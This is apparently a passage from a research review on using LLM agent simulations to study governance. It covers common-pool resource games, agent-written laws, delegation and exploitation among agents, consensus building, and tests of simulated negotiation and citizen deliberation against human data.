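Shi and colleagues compared this method with two that left the choices to LLM agents. In the first, an agent playing a farmer saw information about water, yields and costs and chose a number of fields. In the second, a language model also wrote the payoffs, usually for a simple choice between high and low water use, and the agents chose their actions without a solver. The researchers told the agents to be altruistic, balanced or rational, with "rational" meaning purely self-interested. The table shows the poorest household's budget after 100 years.

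| Method | Model | Altruistic | Balanced | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | DeepSeek-R1 | −1,204 | −2,792 | −7,133 |
| Direct choice | gpt-oss-20b | −2,250 | −1,438 | −5,250 |
| Direct choice | QwQ-32B | −970 | −1,504 | −1,215 |
| LLM-written game | DeepSeek-R1 | −668 | −399 | −3,874 |
| LLM-written game | gpt-oss-20b | −3,122 | −278 | −895 |
| LLM-written game | QwQ-32B | −1,157 | −3,874 | −3,874 |

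The poorest household ended in debt in all 18 cases. Without the tax, the solver's poorest household ended at −246 and its richest at 3,310. With a tax of 0.25, the poorest ended at 4,042 and the richest at 4,620, so even the richest household was better off. Every household also kept both farming and fishing. Raising the tax to 1 lowered budgets slightly, to between 3,950 and 4,550.

Giving the farmers an altruistic or balanced character usually helped the poorest household, but less reliably than Shi and colleagues suggest. They describe the benefit as consistent except where QwQ-32B gave identical results for two characters. But in their table, the poorest household did worse with the balanced QwQ-32B farmers who chose directly, and with the altruistic gpt-oss-20b farmers in the LLM-written game, than with their rational counterparts.

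The untaxed equilibrium also left the poorest household with less debt than any of the prompted characters, so selfishness can't fully explain the agents' poor results. In the LLM-written games, agents kept paying to irrigate as their budgets shrank and never chose zero fields, even when their strategy was "low". The solver avoided much of this waste because its payoff formula limited irrigation to what a household could afford.

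These results show what equilibrium play would do under the tax, but not how LLM agents or real farmers would respond, because the study never tested either group under the tax. The comparison changes both the payoffs and the decision-maker, so it can't separate their effects. A follow-up study could do so by giving the LLM farmers the taxed payoff formula and checking whether they irrigate less.

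The solver also makes assumptions that a government couldn't take for granted. Its farmers consider only the current year's payoffs, pay the tax in full and correctly predict their neighbours' plans. The reported budgets are the sum of farming and fishing income, so they may not account for the tax households pay.

### Overfishing and sanctions

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each from a full lake, and it will be full again the next month. The researchers ran the simulation for 12 months and also tested equivalent versions with sheep on a pasture and factories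 on a river.

How selfish players act depends on whether they know when the game ends. If they know month 12 is the last, they will take everything they can in that month. In month 11, an agent that leaves a ton in the lake creates two tons for month 12, but it can expect only a fifth of them, or 0.4 tons, so it does better by taking the ton now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the players empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tons each on average.

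If it is uncertain when the game will end, moderate fishing can also be an equilibrium. Suppose every agent takes 10 tons a month but would empty the lake after any overfishing. An agent that overfishes can take 60 tons once, because the others take 40. Cooperating yields at least as much if the agent expects the game to last six months or more, including the current one.

Four of the 13 models in the main results emptied the resource in the first month of every run and averaged exactly 20 units per agent, as in the equilibrium with a known end. They probably didn't reach this outcome by strategic reasoning. Scores on a separate test of choosing a sustainable catch explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models, and Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to foresee the long-term effects of overuse. GPT-4o, the best performer, preserved the resource for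 the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs and earned 66 units per agent, out of a possible 120.

Agents running on the better models overused the resource by about 22% more when they couldn't talk to each other, as would be expected if they needed conversation to agree on a limit. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone overfished added four months to the average survival time. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, but the sentence added to the prompt also included the exact sustainable limit, which weaker models often couldn't calculate.

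Better reasoning doesn't always improve cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied a public goods game in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders. Ordinary models overwhelmingly joined. Most reasoning models stayed out, so they met more free-riding and earned less, both individually and as a group. If every player were selfish and punishment were costly, nobody would punish in the final round, and there would be little reason to join. But the ordinary models' sanctions reduced free-riding, so staying out was a poor response to agents like them.

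### Laws that agents write themselves

In GovSim, the researchers fixed the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws for the fishery as short programs and vote on them. He tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 fish a round. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the community survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

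In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. Self-government raised the survival rate from 0% to only 2.5%. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, but when the preview identified the member to be removed, they passed only 1.6% of these laws.

A voter that cared only about its own survival would support removing another agent in such a shortage and oppose its own removal. The agents partly behaved this way. Qwen 3.5 122B, for instance, supported its own bills 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% when it named Qwen's agent. But self-interest doesn't explain why agents so rarely removed others, or why the way a law was presented mattered so much. In a controlled test, voters approved the same law 8% of the time when it would remove a named agent at once and 55% when it would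 do so only in a later crisis. The difference remained when voters were shown the full program.

Changing the resources worked better than giving the agents laws alone. With a treasury of 100 fish, the community avoided starvation in 27.5% of runs, usually by redistributing the fish and keeping all five members. When the agents could reason at length, the community avoided starvation at the same rate, but always by removing a member.

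### Agents that choose their own leaders

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies whether 30 agents form several governing centres or concentrate power in one. Agents can stay independent or join a group led by another agent, called the "centre". Each group's fee of 1 per round is split equally among its members. Ordinary members also lose 0.6 per round for giving up control. A centre can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from it in each remaining round of a five-round term, but an exploited member must leave when the term ends.

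The payoffs imply a minimum group size of three agents. An independent agent pays the whole fee of 1, while a member of an honestly run group of size m pays 1/m + 0.6, so joining is cheaper only if m is greater than 2.5.

They also imply that the threat of departure keeps the centre honest only in groups of at most seven. Exploiting one member for a full term is worth about 1.96 to the centre, allowing for a 1% chance that the game ends after each round. If the member leaves and nobody replaces it, the centre pays a larger share of the fee from then on. That increase costs the centre about 2.26 in total in a group of seven, which is more than it gains from exploitation, but only about 1.70 in a group of eight. The 30 agents would therefore need at least five groups, each with three to seven members, for everyone to have an honest centre.

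Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with GPT-6 Luna agents and told each to maximise its own total payoff. Half began with one centre in charge of everyone, and half with independent agents. Two or more groups of the predicted size existed at the same time in 117 of the 200 terms, but they kept growing, breaking up and re-forming. Agents spent only 25% to 29% of their time in groups of that size. After the first term, centres exploited their members about half the time in the simulations that began with one centre and 42% of the time in the others. In those that began with one centre, centres took so much of the gain from sharing fees that members did worse overall than they would have done alone.

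Some of the exploitation may have been rational. The theory assumes that members who leave are never replaced, but in the simulation centres could recruit new members, and former members could later regain the option to rejoin. In a group of three, exploiting one member is unprofitable for the centre only if that member's place then stays empty for about 14 rounds. In a group of seven, it would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds. A centre that expects to fill the place within a term or two therefore has a reason to exploit even in a small group.

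The researchers then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as a centre. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly mentioned replacement members, while Luna's mostly mentioned the lasting increase in fees. The two models may have had the same goal but different beliefs about the future. Their explanations don't prove this, but an experimenter could test it by telling both models how quickly members return.

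Sol's timing is harder to explain as payoff maximisation. Sol often began exploiting additional members in the second, third or fourth round of a term, although starting in the first round would have brought in more money with the same eventual consequences.

### Forecast, benchmark or design tool

Equilibrium analysis predicted LLM play poorly in the regulation game, where two models with the same payoffs often behaved differently. It was more useful as a design tool, because it identified the enforcement cost above which honest regulation would break down and showed that a reward for regulators could increase compliance when a heavier fine would not. Those conclusions apply to players who respond to the stated incentives, which real regulators may not do.

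Equilibrium analysis again helped with policy design in the Amu Darya case by identifying a tax worth testing, but it predicted the tax's effect only for the farmers modeled in the solver.

The fishery and governing-centres studies both used equilibrium analysis as a benchmark. In the fishery, an analyst can use it to tell whether agents did better than short-sighted, selfish players would, but needs other tests to find out why. In the governing-centres study, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say their result shows which arrangements are feasible, without predicting that agents will choose them. Comparing the simulation with that benchmark drew attention to the assumption that nobody replaces a member who leaves. Researchers can change this assumption in the next experiment.

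## Consensus building as a model of governance

Manoranjan and Gaikwad suggest deliberation as an alternative to equilibrium analysis, but deliberation can mean anything from a public meeting to a formal negotiation. Consensus building is one of its more precise forms. It is a structured, usually facilitated process in which stakeholders seek an agreement nearly all can accept. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* (Susskind, McKearnan and Thomas-Larmer, 1999) sets out the procedure for groups that would otherwise debate motions and decide by a bare majority.

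### The procedure

Suppose a government, an industry association, a campaign group and a citizens' group disagree about a new limit on factory emissions. Consensus building begins with a conflict assessment, in which a neutral outsider interviews the obvious stakeholders in confidence and asks them who else could help or block an agreement. The assessor interviews those people too, then writes a report on what each kind of stakeholder wants, where they might agree and whether talks are worth holding. If a key group refuses to attend even a first meeting, the process can't go ahead.

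An organisation with enough standing then convenes the parties. Each group picks its own representative, and those present look for anyone whose absence would make the talks less credible. They can appoint a proxy for people who are hard to represent, such as future generations. Everyone signs ground rules on matters such as how to deal with the press and make decisions.

Without further rules, each party would bring its own experts and its own version of the facts. In joint fact-finding, the parties decide together what information they need, who should produce it and how. The association and the campaign group might then agree on what filters cost but still disagree about whether they are worth it.

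Next, the parties invent options before they commit to any. Susskind and colleagues distinguish a party's position, which is what it says it must have, from the interests behind it. The association's position may be "no new limit", while its interest is to avoid replacing every filter in the same year. A facilitator can ask "what if" the limit took effect over six years, and the parties can discuss the idea without accepting it. They then combine several issues into a package in which each party gives way on what it cares about least. A neutral drafter keeps a single text and revises it without showing who asked for which change.

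Near the end, the facilitator asks whether anyone can't live with the text. Objectors have to suggest a change that would satisfy them without making the agreement less attractive to its supporters. The group aims for unanimity but can settle for overwhelming support, so that a holdout can't demand concessions on unrelated matters. Susskind and colleagues find it very hard to call anything below 90% a consensus. At that threshold, a group of 20 can proceed with two holdouts, but in a group of four each party has a veto, because three parties make up only 75%.

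Finally, the representatives consult their members and sign the agreement in their own names, which commits them to help carry it out. The agreement should specify who will monitor it, how to reconvene the parties if circumstances change or someone breaks a promise, and how it will gain formal force, for example as conditions in a government permit. Many consensus-building groups can only advise, and an official makes the decision.

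### Bargaining and reaching an understanding

Much of the theory behind deliberation comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished two kinds of action in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In strategic action, people try to get what they want by influencing what others do, for instance with offers, threats or deception. In communicative action, they try to reach a shared understanding and coordinate on that basis. When people act communicatively, anyone who makes a claim implies that it is true, that it is right by norms the listeners can accept, and that the speaker means it. Listeners can challenge any of these, and the speaker is then obliged to give reasons.

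"This limit would close our oldest plant" can be either a strategic or a communicative statement. It is strategic if the association says it only to frighten the government, and communicative if the association believes it, offers to open its accounts and would withdraw the claim if the accounts showed otherwise.

In consensus building, parties bargain by trading issues in a package, but joint fact-finding and the rule that people must explain their disagreements resemble communicative action. Susskind and colleagues advise participants never to give up their interests for the sake of harmony. They measure success by whether the parties do better than their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what each could get without a deal.

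Habermas later distinguished a compromise, which the parties may accept for different reasons, from a consensus, which they accept for the same reasons. By that standard, much of what mediators call consensus is compromise. Compromises depend heavily on what each party stands to gain or lose, so an analyst who replaced equilibrium analysis with consensus building would still need to know the parties' payoffs.

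### What a fixed game leaves out

The environmental policy game, with its fixed actions and no communication, has no room for most of this procedure.

In real talks, the parties' aims can change. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, points out that in classical rational choice theory, discussion can change people's minds only by giving them information. For example, someone who has always wanted a clean environment might switch from coal to nuclear power after learning how each affects it. List says discussion can also show people that their opinions are inconsistent, or draw their attention to something they had ignored, such as a policy's effect on strangers. In a game, taking a new consideration like this into account would change the payoffs.

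A designer who simulates consensus building has to decide how one agent's views affect another's, and a theorem of List's limits the choices. It applies when there are more than two options and each person's final ranking of any two depends only on how everybody ranked those two before the discussion. If a few other plausible conditions also hold, such as that discussion never destroys unanimous agreement, nobody's ranking can change. Agents can therefore persuade one another only if the designer relaxes at least one of these conditions, for example by letting what they learn about a third option affect how they rank the first two. But then an agent may gain by lying about the third option.

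Talks can also produce new options, such as a gradual switch to clean production in return for a loan guarantee. An analyst could add that option and solve the larger game, but only after someone had thought of it. In a simulation of consensus building, the agents would have to think of it themselves, and another part of the simulation would have to work out its costs and effects, because an agent can write "a green fund will cover the losses" when no such money exists.

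The parties may disagree about what they are deciding. The Industrialist might see the debt crisis as a question about jobs, the Activist as one about pollution and the Government as one about its credit rating. A conflict assessment helps set an agenda they can all accept. Susskind and colleagues warn that some parties will stay away if the agenda is too narrow, and others may drop out if it is too broad. In a fixed game, the designer defines the issue for all the players in advance.

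### How discussion can remove a voting cycle

If talks don't end in agreement, the group may still have to vote. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, shows that voting can fail even when every voter's preferences are consistent. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argue that deliberation can create the conditions under which voting works.

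Take three voters who rank three sources of electricity from best to worst:

| Voter | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, gas, wind |
| B | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| C | Wind, coal, gas | Wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, A and C prefer coal to gas, A and B prefer gas to wind, and B and C prefer wind to coal. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, which makes a majority cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the group votes first between coal and gas, coal wins and then loses to wind. If it votes first between gas and wind, gas wins and then loses to coal.

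Now suppose the discussion leads all three to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and pollution. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. C cares most about pollution and so moves gas above coal. All three rankings are now single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Gas beats coal with the votes of B and C, and beats wind with the votes of A and B. The cycle has disappeared, although the voters still have three different favourites.

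The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this holds generally. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The voters can want different outcomes as long as they share the same ordering of the options along that line.

But C may have had a good reason for the original ranking. New gas plants might run for 40 years, while the old coal plants might be due to close soon. If the discussion showed C that this was wrong, the new ranking is better informed. If C dropped the point because everyone else was talking about cost and pollution, the group has lost a relevant argument, and the vote looks just as orderly. List discusses the related objection that many issues don't fit on a single line, and replies that weaker conditions can also prevent cycles. He also notes that several studies have found that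 cycles are rare even without deliberation, so the practical benefit may be small.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tests the idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues. In these events, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing papers and spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants answer the same questions before and after. For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order of the options that made the largest share of participants' rankings single-peaked, and recorded that share.

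The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on seven issues that had received little public attention, most of them about electricity policy in Texas, and fell by about half a point on three prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell on average, so people weren't simply coming to agree. Single-peakedness increased by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the rest.

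This is good evidence for Dryzek and List's argument when members of the public discuss an unfamiliar issue. Stakeholders in a policy dispute have often argued about it for years, so they would probably respond more like participants did on the three prominent issues. Even on those, the better-informed participants gained 8 points. But stakeholders may be more stubborn than a random sample of the public. According to PoliSciData, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy found in 2021 that deliberation among strongly opinionated participants can make a group's preferences less coherent.

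### Talk as a strategic move

Game theorists can also model the discussion as part of the game. They call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not directly change anyone's payoff and nobody can verify it. Members of a group have no reason to lie if they would all agree on what to do given the same information, but they may have one if they would still disagree.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, illustrate this with a jury of three. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points to guilt or innocence but may be misleading. Two of the jurors are cautious and would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt. The third is less cautious and would convict if even one did. The jurors tell each other what they saw and then vote, and conviction must be unanimous.

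Suppose the less cautious juror saw evidence of innocence and expects the other two to be honest. This juror's report can change the verdict only if both of the others saw evidence of guilt. In that case, an honest report would lead them to acquit. But the less cautious juror considers two pieces of evidence of guilt more than enough to convict, and so does better by lying. An industry delegate has the same reason to hide an unfavourable test result when a group is deciding whether to approve a pesticide.

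Honesty can be rational under majority rule if the jurors don't know how cautious the others are. A lie might then persuade two less cautious jurors to convict someone when none of the evidence points to guilt, which the liar doesn't want either. Let p be the probability that a piece of evidence is correct and q the probability that any other juror is cautious. The less cautious juror reports evidence of innocence honestly if

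((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p)/((1 − p)³ + p³).

If the evidence is right 80% of the time, q must be at most about 0.64. For a cautious juror who saw evidence of guilt, the same calculation requires q to be at least about 0.36. Under the unanimity rule, this uncertainty doesn't help, because each juror can still block a conviction in the final vote and so risks nothing by falsely reporting evidence of guilt.

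This is a problem for consensus building, which combines a near-unanimity rule with an assessment that shows everyone what the parties want. Joint fact-finding may remedy this. List cites work by Jérôme Mathis showing that unanimity can encourage honesty when people can present verifiable evidence. A test the parties commissioned together is such evidence, whereas a delegate's summary of a confidential company study is cheap talk.

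People also seem to be more honest than the theory requires. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups with common or conflicting interests decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the voting rule affected outcomes much as theory predicted. With discussion, the rule mattered much less, the groups made more efficient decisions, and participants consistently revealed their private information in their messages. Small groups in a laboratory may be a poor guide to a national debate, though. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, proves that in sufficiently large electorates with partly conflicting interests, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule.

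Even when all parties are completely honest, each one's best alternative still limits what it will accept. If the Industrialist in the debt crisis expects failed talks to lead to the Tragedy of the Commons, it will agree to the Green Transition only if the package more than makes up for the 12 points it would lose. If it expects the other three to respond to failure with full pressure, anything above 6.5 points is enough. Whether it should believe that threat depends on whether the others would want to carry it out, which is the kind of question equilibrium analysis is designed to answer.

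The agreement also has to hold after everyone signs it. If the Industrialist receives its compensation in advance, it can gain another 6.5 points by polluting while the others keep their promises. The parties could prevent this by compensating it only for clean production or by setting a penalty greater than 6.5 points. If the Industrialist came to value clean production during the talks, it would need less compensation and less policing. Deliberation can contribute most by changing the parties' aims in this way, because that can allow agreements that bargaining alone can't reach.

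### The record of negotiated rulemaking

The United States has tested a version of this procedure called negotiated rulemaking, in which a federal agency and the groups that a regulation would affect try to agree on a draft before the agency formally proposes it. Harter (1982) recommended the method as a cure for the "malaise" of American rulemaking, and its supporters expected fewer lawsuits, faster decisions and better rules. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 gave the method a legal framework, under which agencies must announce the talks publicly and still put the resulting draft through the usual notice and public comment.

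Coglianese (1997) found in *Assessing Consensus* that negotiation had produced only 35 final rules in 13 years, while agencies issued more than 3,000 rules a year through the ordinary process. Opponents had challenged six of the Environmental Protection Agency's 12 negotiated rules in court. Government Executive's *Study* (1998) reports that about a quarter of all the agency's rules face a legal challenge. It also reports Coglianese's finding that negotiation saved no time.

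Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a one-in-four chance of being challenged, six or more would still be challenged about 5% of the time. The agency also didn't choose rules for negotiation at random and may have picked unusually contentious ones. But the figures are evidence against the promise that negotiation would greatly reduce litigation. Harter disputed Coglianese's methods in 2000, arguing among other things that the lawsuits were less serious than the count suggested. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that the criticisms lacked support.

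Other researchers asked participants for their views. Kerwin and Langbein's *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) reports the first phase of a study that later compared negotiated with conventional rules, and Freeman and Langbein's *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000) summarises both phases. Participants in negotiations reported learning more than those in conventional rulemaking, thought the rules were better and were more satisfied, although 95% also named something they disliked. They were still more satisfied after the researchers controlled for how much they thought the rule benefited their own organisation. They had about the same influence on the agency as participants in conventional rulemaking.

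Freeman and Langbein call this a gain in legitimacy, which they define as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it. That definition leaves out everyone else the rule affects. It also makes the two sets of findings compatible, since a rule can be acceptable to the people who negotiated it and still be challenged in court.

This record suggests several outcomes to measure in simulations of such talks, besides whether the agents agree. A realistic simulation should sometimes end in an agreement that outsiders challenge, and its participants should learn from one another even when their influence on the result does not increase.

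### An AI mediator for human groups

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different kind of facilitated discussion in 2024. Their system, the Habermas Machine, uses language models to help small groups find common ground on political questions. Each person first writes an opinion in private. One model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then uses the predicted rankings to select a statement. The members criticise it in writing, and the system revises it.

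The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also tended to converge after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

The human mediators were participants who took on the role, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional mediator. Despite its name, the system involves little of what Habermas meant by communicative action, because the participants wrote to the mediator and didn't question one another. They also didn't have to pay for anything or keep a promise, so the experiments tested only whether people could agree on a statement. A mediator that is good at this could help with the single text in consensus building, but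 the parties would still need to find facts, trade concessions and enforce the result.

A mediator also leaves people to speak for themselves, as most participants in Prabhu's trial of AI delegates would have preferred to do.

### Consensus between unequal parties

An agreement that everyone signs can still be unfair. In the debt crisis, the Industrialist can demand compensation because it does well without an agreement. A Citizen who must live with the pollution if talks fail has much less bargaining power and might accept almost any improvement. The signatures on the final text don't show this difference. Susskind and colleagues acknowledge the pessimists' view that differences in power sometimes let one side demand what it wants or walk away.

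Taking part also burdens some groups more than others. Smaller and poorer groups in the American negotiations found it harder to decide whether to join, and reported having fewer resources than the other parties. Freeman and Langbein found no sign that this gave richer groups undue influence over the outcome. However, Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found inequality in both negotiated and conventional rulemaking, and concluded that the outcomes of negotiated rules may be more unequal.

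Power can also affect the talks before they begin. Critics of negotiated rulemaking pointed out that an agency could rig the result by choosing whom to invite. The 1999 procedure guards against this by having a neutral assessor look for missing parties, but whoever hires the assessor may still influence who is included. Toda Peace Institute's *Process Design Pathways Towards Deliberative Dialogue to Transform Conflict* (2026) gives this problem more attention. It recommends that the parties help design the process, and treats attention to power as a condition for changing entrenched conflicts.

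A simulation can easily leave out inequalities between the parties. A language model playing a village can write as fluently and attend as many meetings as one playing a multinational company. To represent the difference, a designer would have to give the village fewer experts and less time, and specify what each party can do if the talks fail.

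## Tests of simulated negotiation and deliberation

Simulated deliberation needs the same tests as equilibrium analysis. If it describes what stakeholders do, simulated talks should end roughly as real ones do, and a change of wording shouldn't determine the result.

### Five agents negotiate a regulation

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) uses three simulations modelled on negotiated rulemaking. In the first, a Capital Markets Authority, two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group discuss limits on banks' trading. The second is a variant in which the industry presents a united front. The third is about whose electricity to cut in an emergency.

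Each negotiation lasts at most 15 turns, or three per agent. On its turn, an agent reads a private brief with its ranked objectives and red lines, and the last five moves. It then supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counterproposal or walks out, and gives a short reason. Every prompt includes a warning that the authority will decide any unresolved issues after the last turn.

A simple program classifies the ending from the last ten moves. It records a compromise if at least three were concessions, made by two or more agents. It records a consensus if at least eight were support or concessions and nobody held out in the final round. Otherwise, the talks have ended without agreement and the authority decides.

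Some agents also kept a private ledger of five short notes, which they updated before each move: their own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of their opponents, and the open issues. The table shows how many of 45 negotiations, 15 from each simulation, ended in agreement.

| Model | No ledger | No ledger, reasoning mode on | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
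| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | Not available | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Only 1 of 315 negotiations reached agreement without the ledger, compared with 141 of 180 with it. Reasoning mode, in which a model thinks privately before it answers, didn't help, but it changed what the failures looked like. GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on every turn of every negotiation. In the electricity simulation, DeepSeek's agents took a different path each time and softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, but every run ended with some party still rejecting a core demand, usually the utilities' demand to recover their costs. An analyst who checked only whether the transcripts were lively and varied would have missed these failures.

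Andric ran further tests, mostly with Gemini, to find out why the ledger worked:

- Agents without a ledger still never agreed when they had as much room to write as the ledger agents.
- Notebooks with other headings, such as general notes on the process, produced no agreements in 60 runs.
- A private scratchpad with no headings produced none in 15.
- A ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained also produced none in 15.
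- A ledger that avoided the vocabulary of concessions still led to a compromise in all ten runs.

Andric concludes that agents must write the notes about the negotiation themselves. The test with the ready-made summary is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The agents in that test made counterproposals on all 225 turns, so they could only learn from the summary that nobody had softened their position, which gave them little encouragement to do so first. A better test would give agents the notes that another copy of the model had written during a successful negotiation.

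The ledger also wasn't strictly necessary. When Andric reran DeepSeek's reasoning mode with a larger output limit, 2 of 45 negotiations succeeded.

### Whether holding out is a mistake

A party that expects the authority to rule in its favour has no reason to concede, so the universal failure might be rational play in a badly designed game. Andric's main reply is a test in which simple hand-coded programs played the first banking simulation under the same rules. Programs that became more likely to concede as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, and in 13 when some of their moves were random. Programs that waited until they had seen enough softening from others reached agreement in 7. Programs that never conceded, or conceded only after another party had, never reached agreement.

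This shows that the rules permit agreement and that the classifier can recognise it, but not that conceding benefits the program that does it. The programs concede by design, and the simulation has no payoffs for judging whether a concession was a best response.

The prompt gives agents a reason to stand firm. If the talks fail, the authority, which is also one of the five negotiators, will decide "based on positions taken".

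Andric also argues that rational holdouts would produce repetitive transcripts, and DeepSeek's weren't repetitive. But a party that wants to impress the authority might well concede small points and keep its core demand, which is roughly what DeepSeek's agents did. The ledger agents succeeded under the same deadline, so holding out wasn't the only option, though the notes may have made them more accommodating rather than more rational. An experimenter could settle much of this by telling each party what it would receive from the authority's decision, then making that decision worse and seeing whether the party concedes.

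Even if holding out was rational, the simulation would still be a poor model of people. Andric cites research in which negotiated rulemaking reached full consensus in roughly a third of cases, even though a government agency would decide there too if talks failed. Adding the ledger doesn't fix this, because Gemini and DeepSeek then agreed almost every time. GPT-5.2 with a ledger agreed in 5 of 15 runs in one banking simulation and 7 of 15 in the other. This is closer to the human figure, but agents could match the overall rate while failing to agree in disputes that people would settle. Andric suggests comparing agents with matched groups of people or with real negotiation records. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) take a step in that direction in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, which uses test cases derived from a climate negotiation exercise.

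Language models fail to agree in some settings but not in others. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they closed 98.9% of deals. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium benchmark, and after losses from delay they kept only 66% of the possible gains. That setting had explicit gains from trade and a penalty for delay, both of which Andric's simulations lack.

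The result also depends on the program's defaults. When an outage made every call to GPT-5.2 fail in the electricity simulation, the program substituted opposition for each missing move, and all the negotiations "ended without agreement". A researcher who looked only at the outcomes would have counted them as further evidence of stubborn agents, but Andric noticed the error, discarded the batch and reran it.

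### Simulated citizens and real surveys

Deliberation among citizens doesn't have to end in a deal, so a simulation of it needs a different check. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) require the agents to start with the same spread of opinions as the population they represent, and to change their views because of what the others say.

To test the starting opinions, the researchers gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two possible answers. They used six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off. The share of personas choosing each answer differed from the human share by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. For example, when asked about housing support for young families, 98% of GPT-6 Sol's personas preferred easier loans over special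 access to new homes, compared with 53% of human respondents.

The personas were also too alike. When GPT-6 Sol answered three of the environmental questions in their original form, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time. Two real people matched on the same characteristics did so 4% to 8% of the time. GPT-6 Sol also did not reliably reproduce differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where one group of people favoured an answer more than another group did, it got the direction right 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

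GPT-6 Sol's average error was 41 points with no persona and 30 with basic demographic facts, but a full life story didn't reduce it further (31 points).

### Changing sides without hearing anyone

A model's own leanings can override its personas in a debate. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) simulated debates among Republicans, Democrats and an agent told only that it was an American, on topics such as gun violence and climate change. The partisans moved toward the neutral agent's view, even when it was absent. Republicans talking only to other Republicans became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme. When the researchers retrained the model to lean Republican, agents with unchanged personas also moved toward Republican views.

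Jang and colleagues borrowed this procedure and added a control. Six agents, three on each side of a question, spoke once in each of three rounds and privately reported their positions after each round. In the control, called a sealed monologue, the same agents spoke just as often but saw only their own earlier statements.

The live discussions looked like deliberation. By the third round, 94% of GPT-6 Sol's statements responded to a specific earlier point, and the average agent had given about four distinct reasons, up from two in its opening statement. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides.

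In the sealed monologues, 39% to 44% did. The groups also reached nearly the same level of agreement with or without discussion. On the housing question, an average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6 Sol agents ended on the same side after a discussion, compared with 5.55 after the monologues. For five of the six models, the average difference across all the questions was less than half an agent.

If agents change sides about as often, and in the same direction, when they can't hear one another, then the reasons they gave each other weren't needed to produce the result. That undermines the claim that they deliberated, because deliberation is supposed to change people's views through the reasons that others give. A transcript can't show this, because an agent may reply to its neighbour's argument and switch sides in the next sentence even though it would have switched anyway.

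Other agents did have some influence. Individual groups' results differed by 0.2 to 0.6 agents more between discussion and monologue than between two runs of the monologue. For GPT-6 Sol, most of this came from the one question that divided its personas, whether to rely on penalties or voluntary efforts to protect the environment. An agent in a monologue may also be persuaded by its own arguments, so a designer who wants only that effect doesn't need a discussion.

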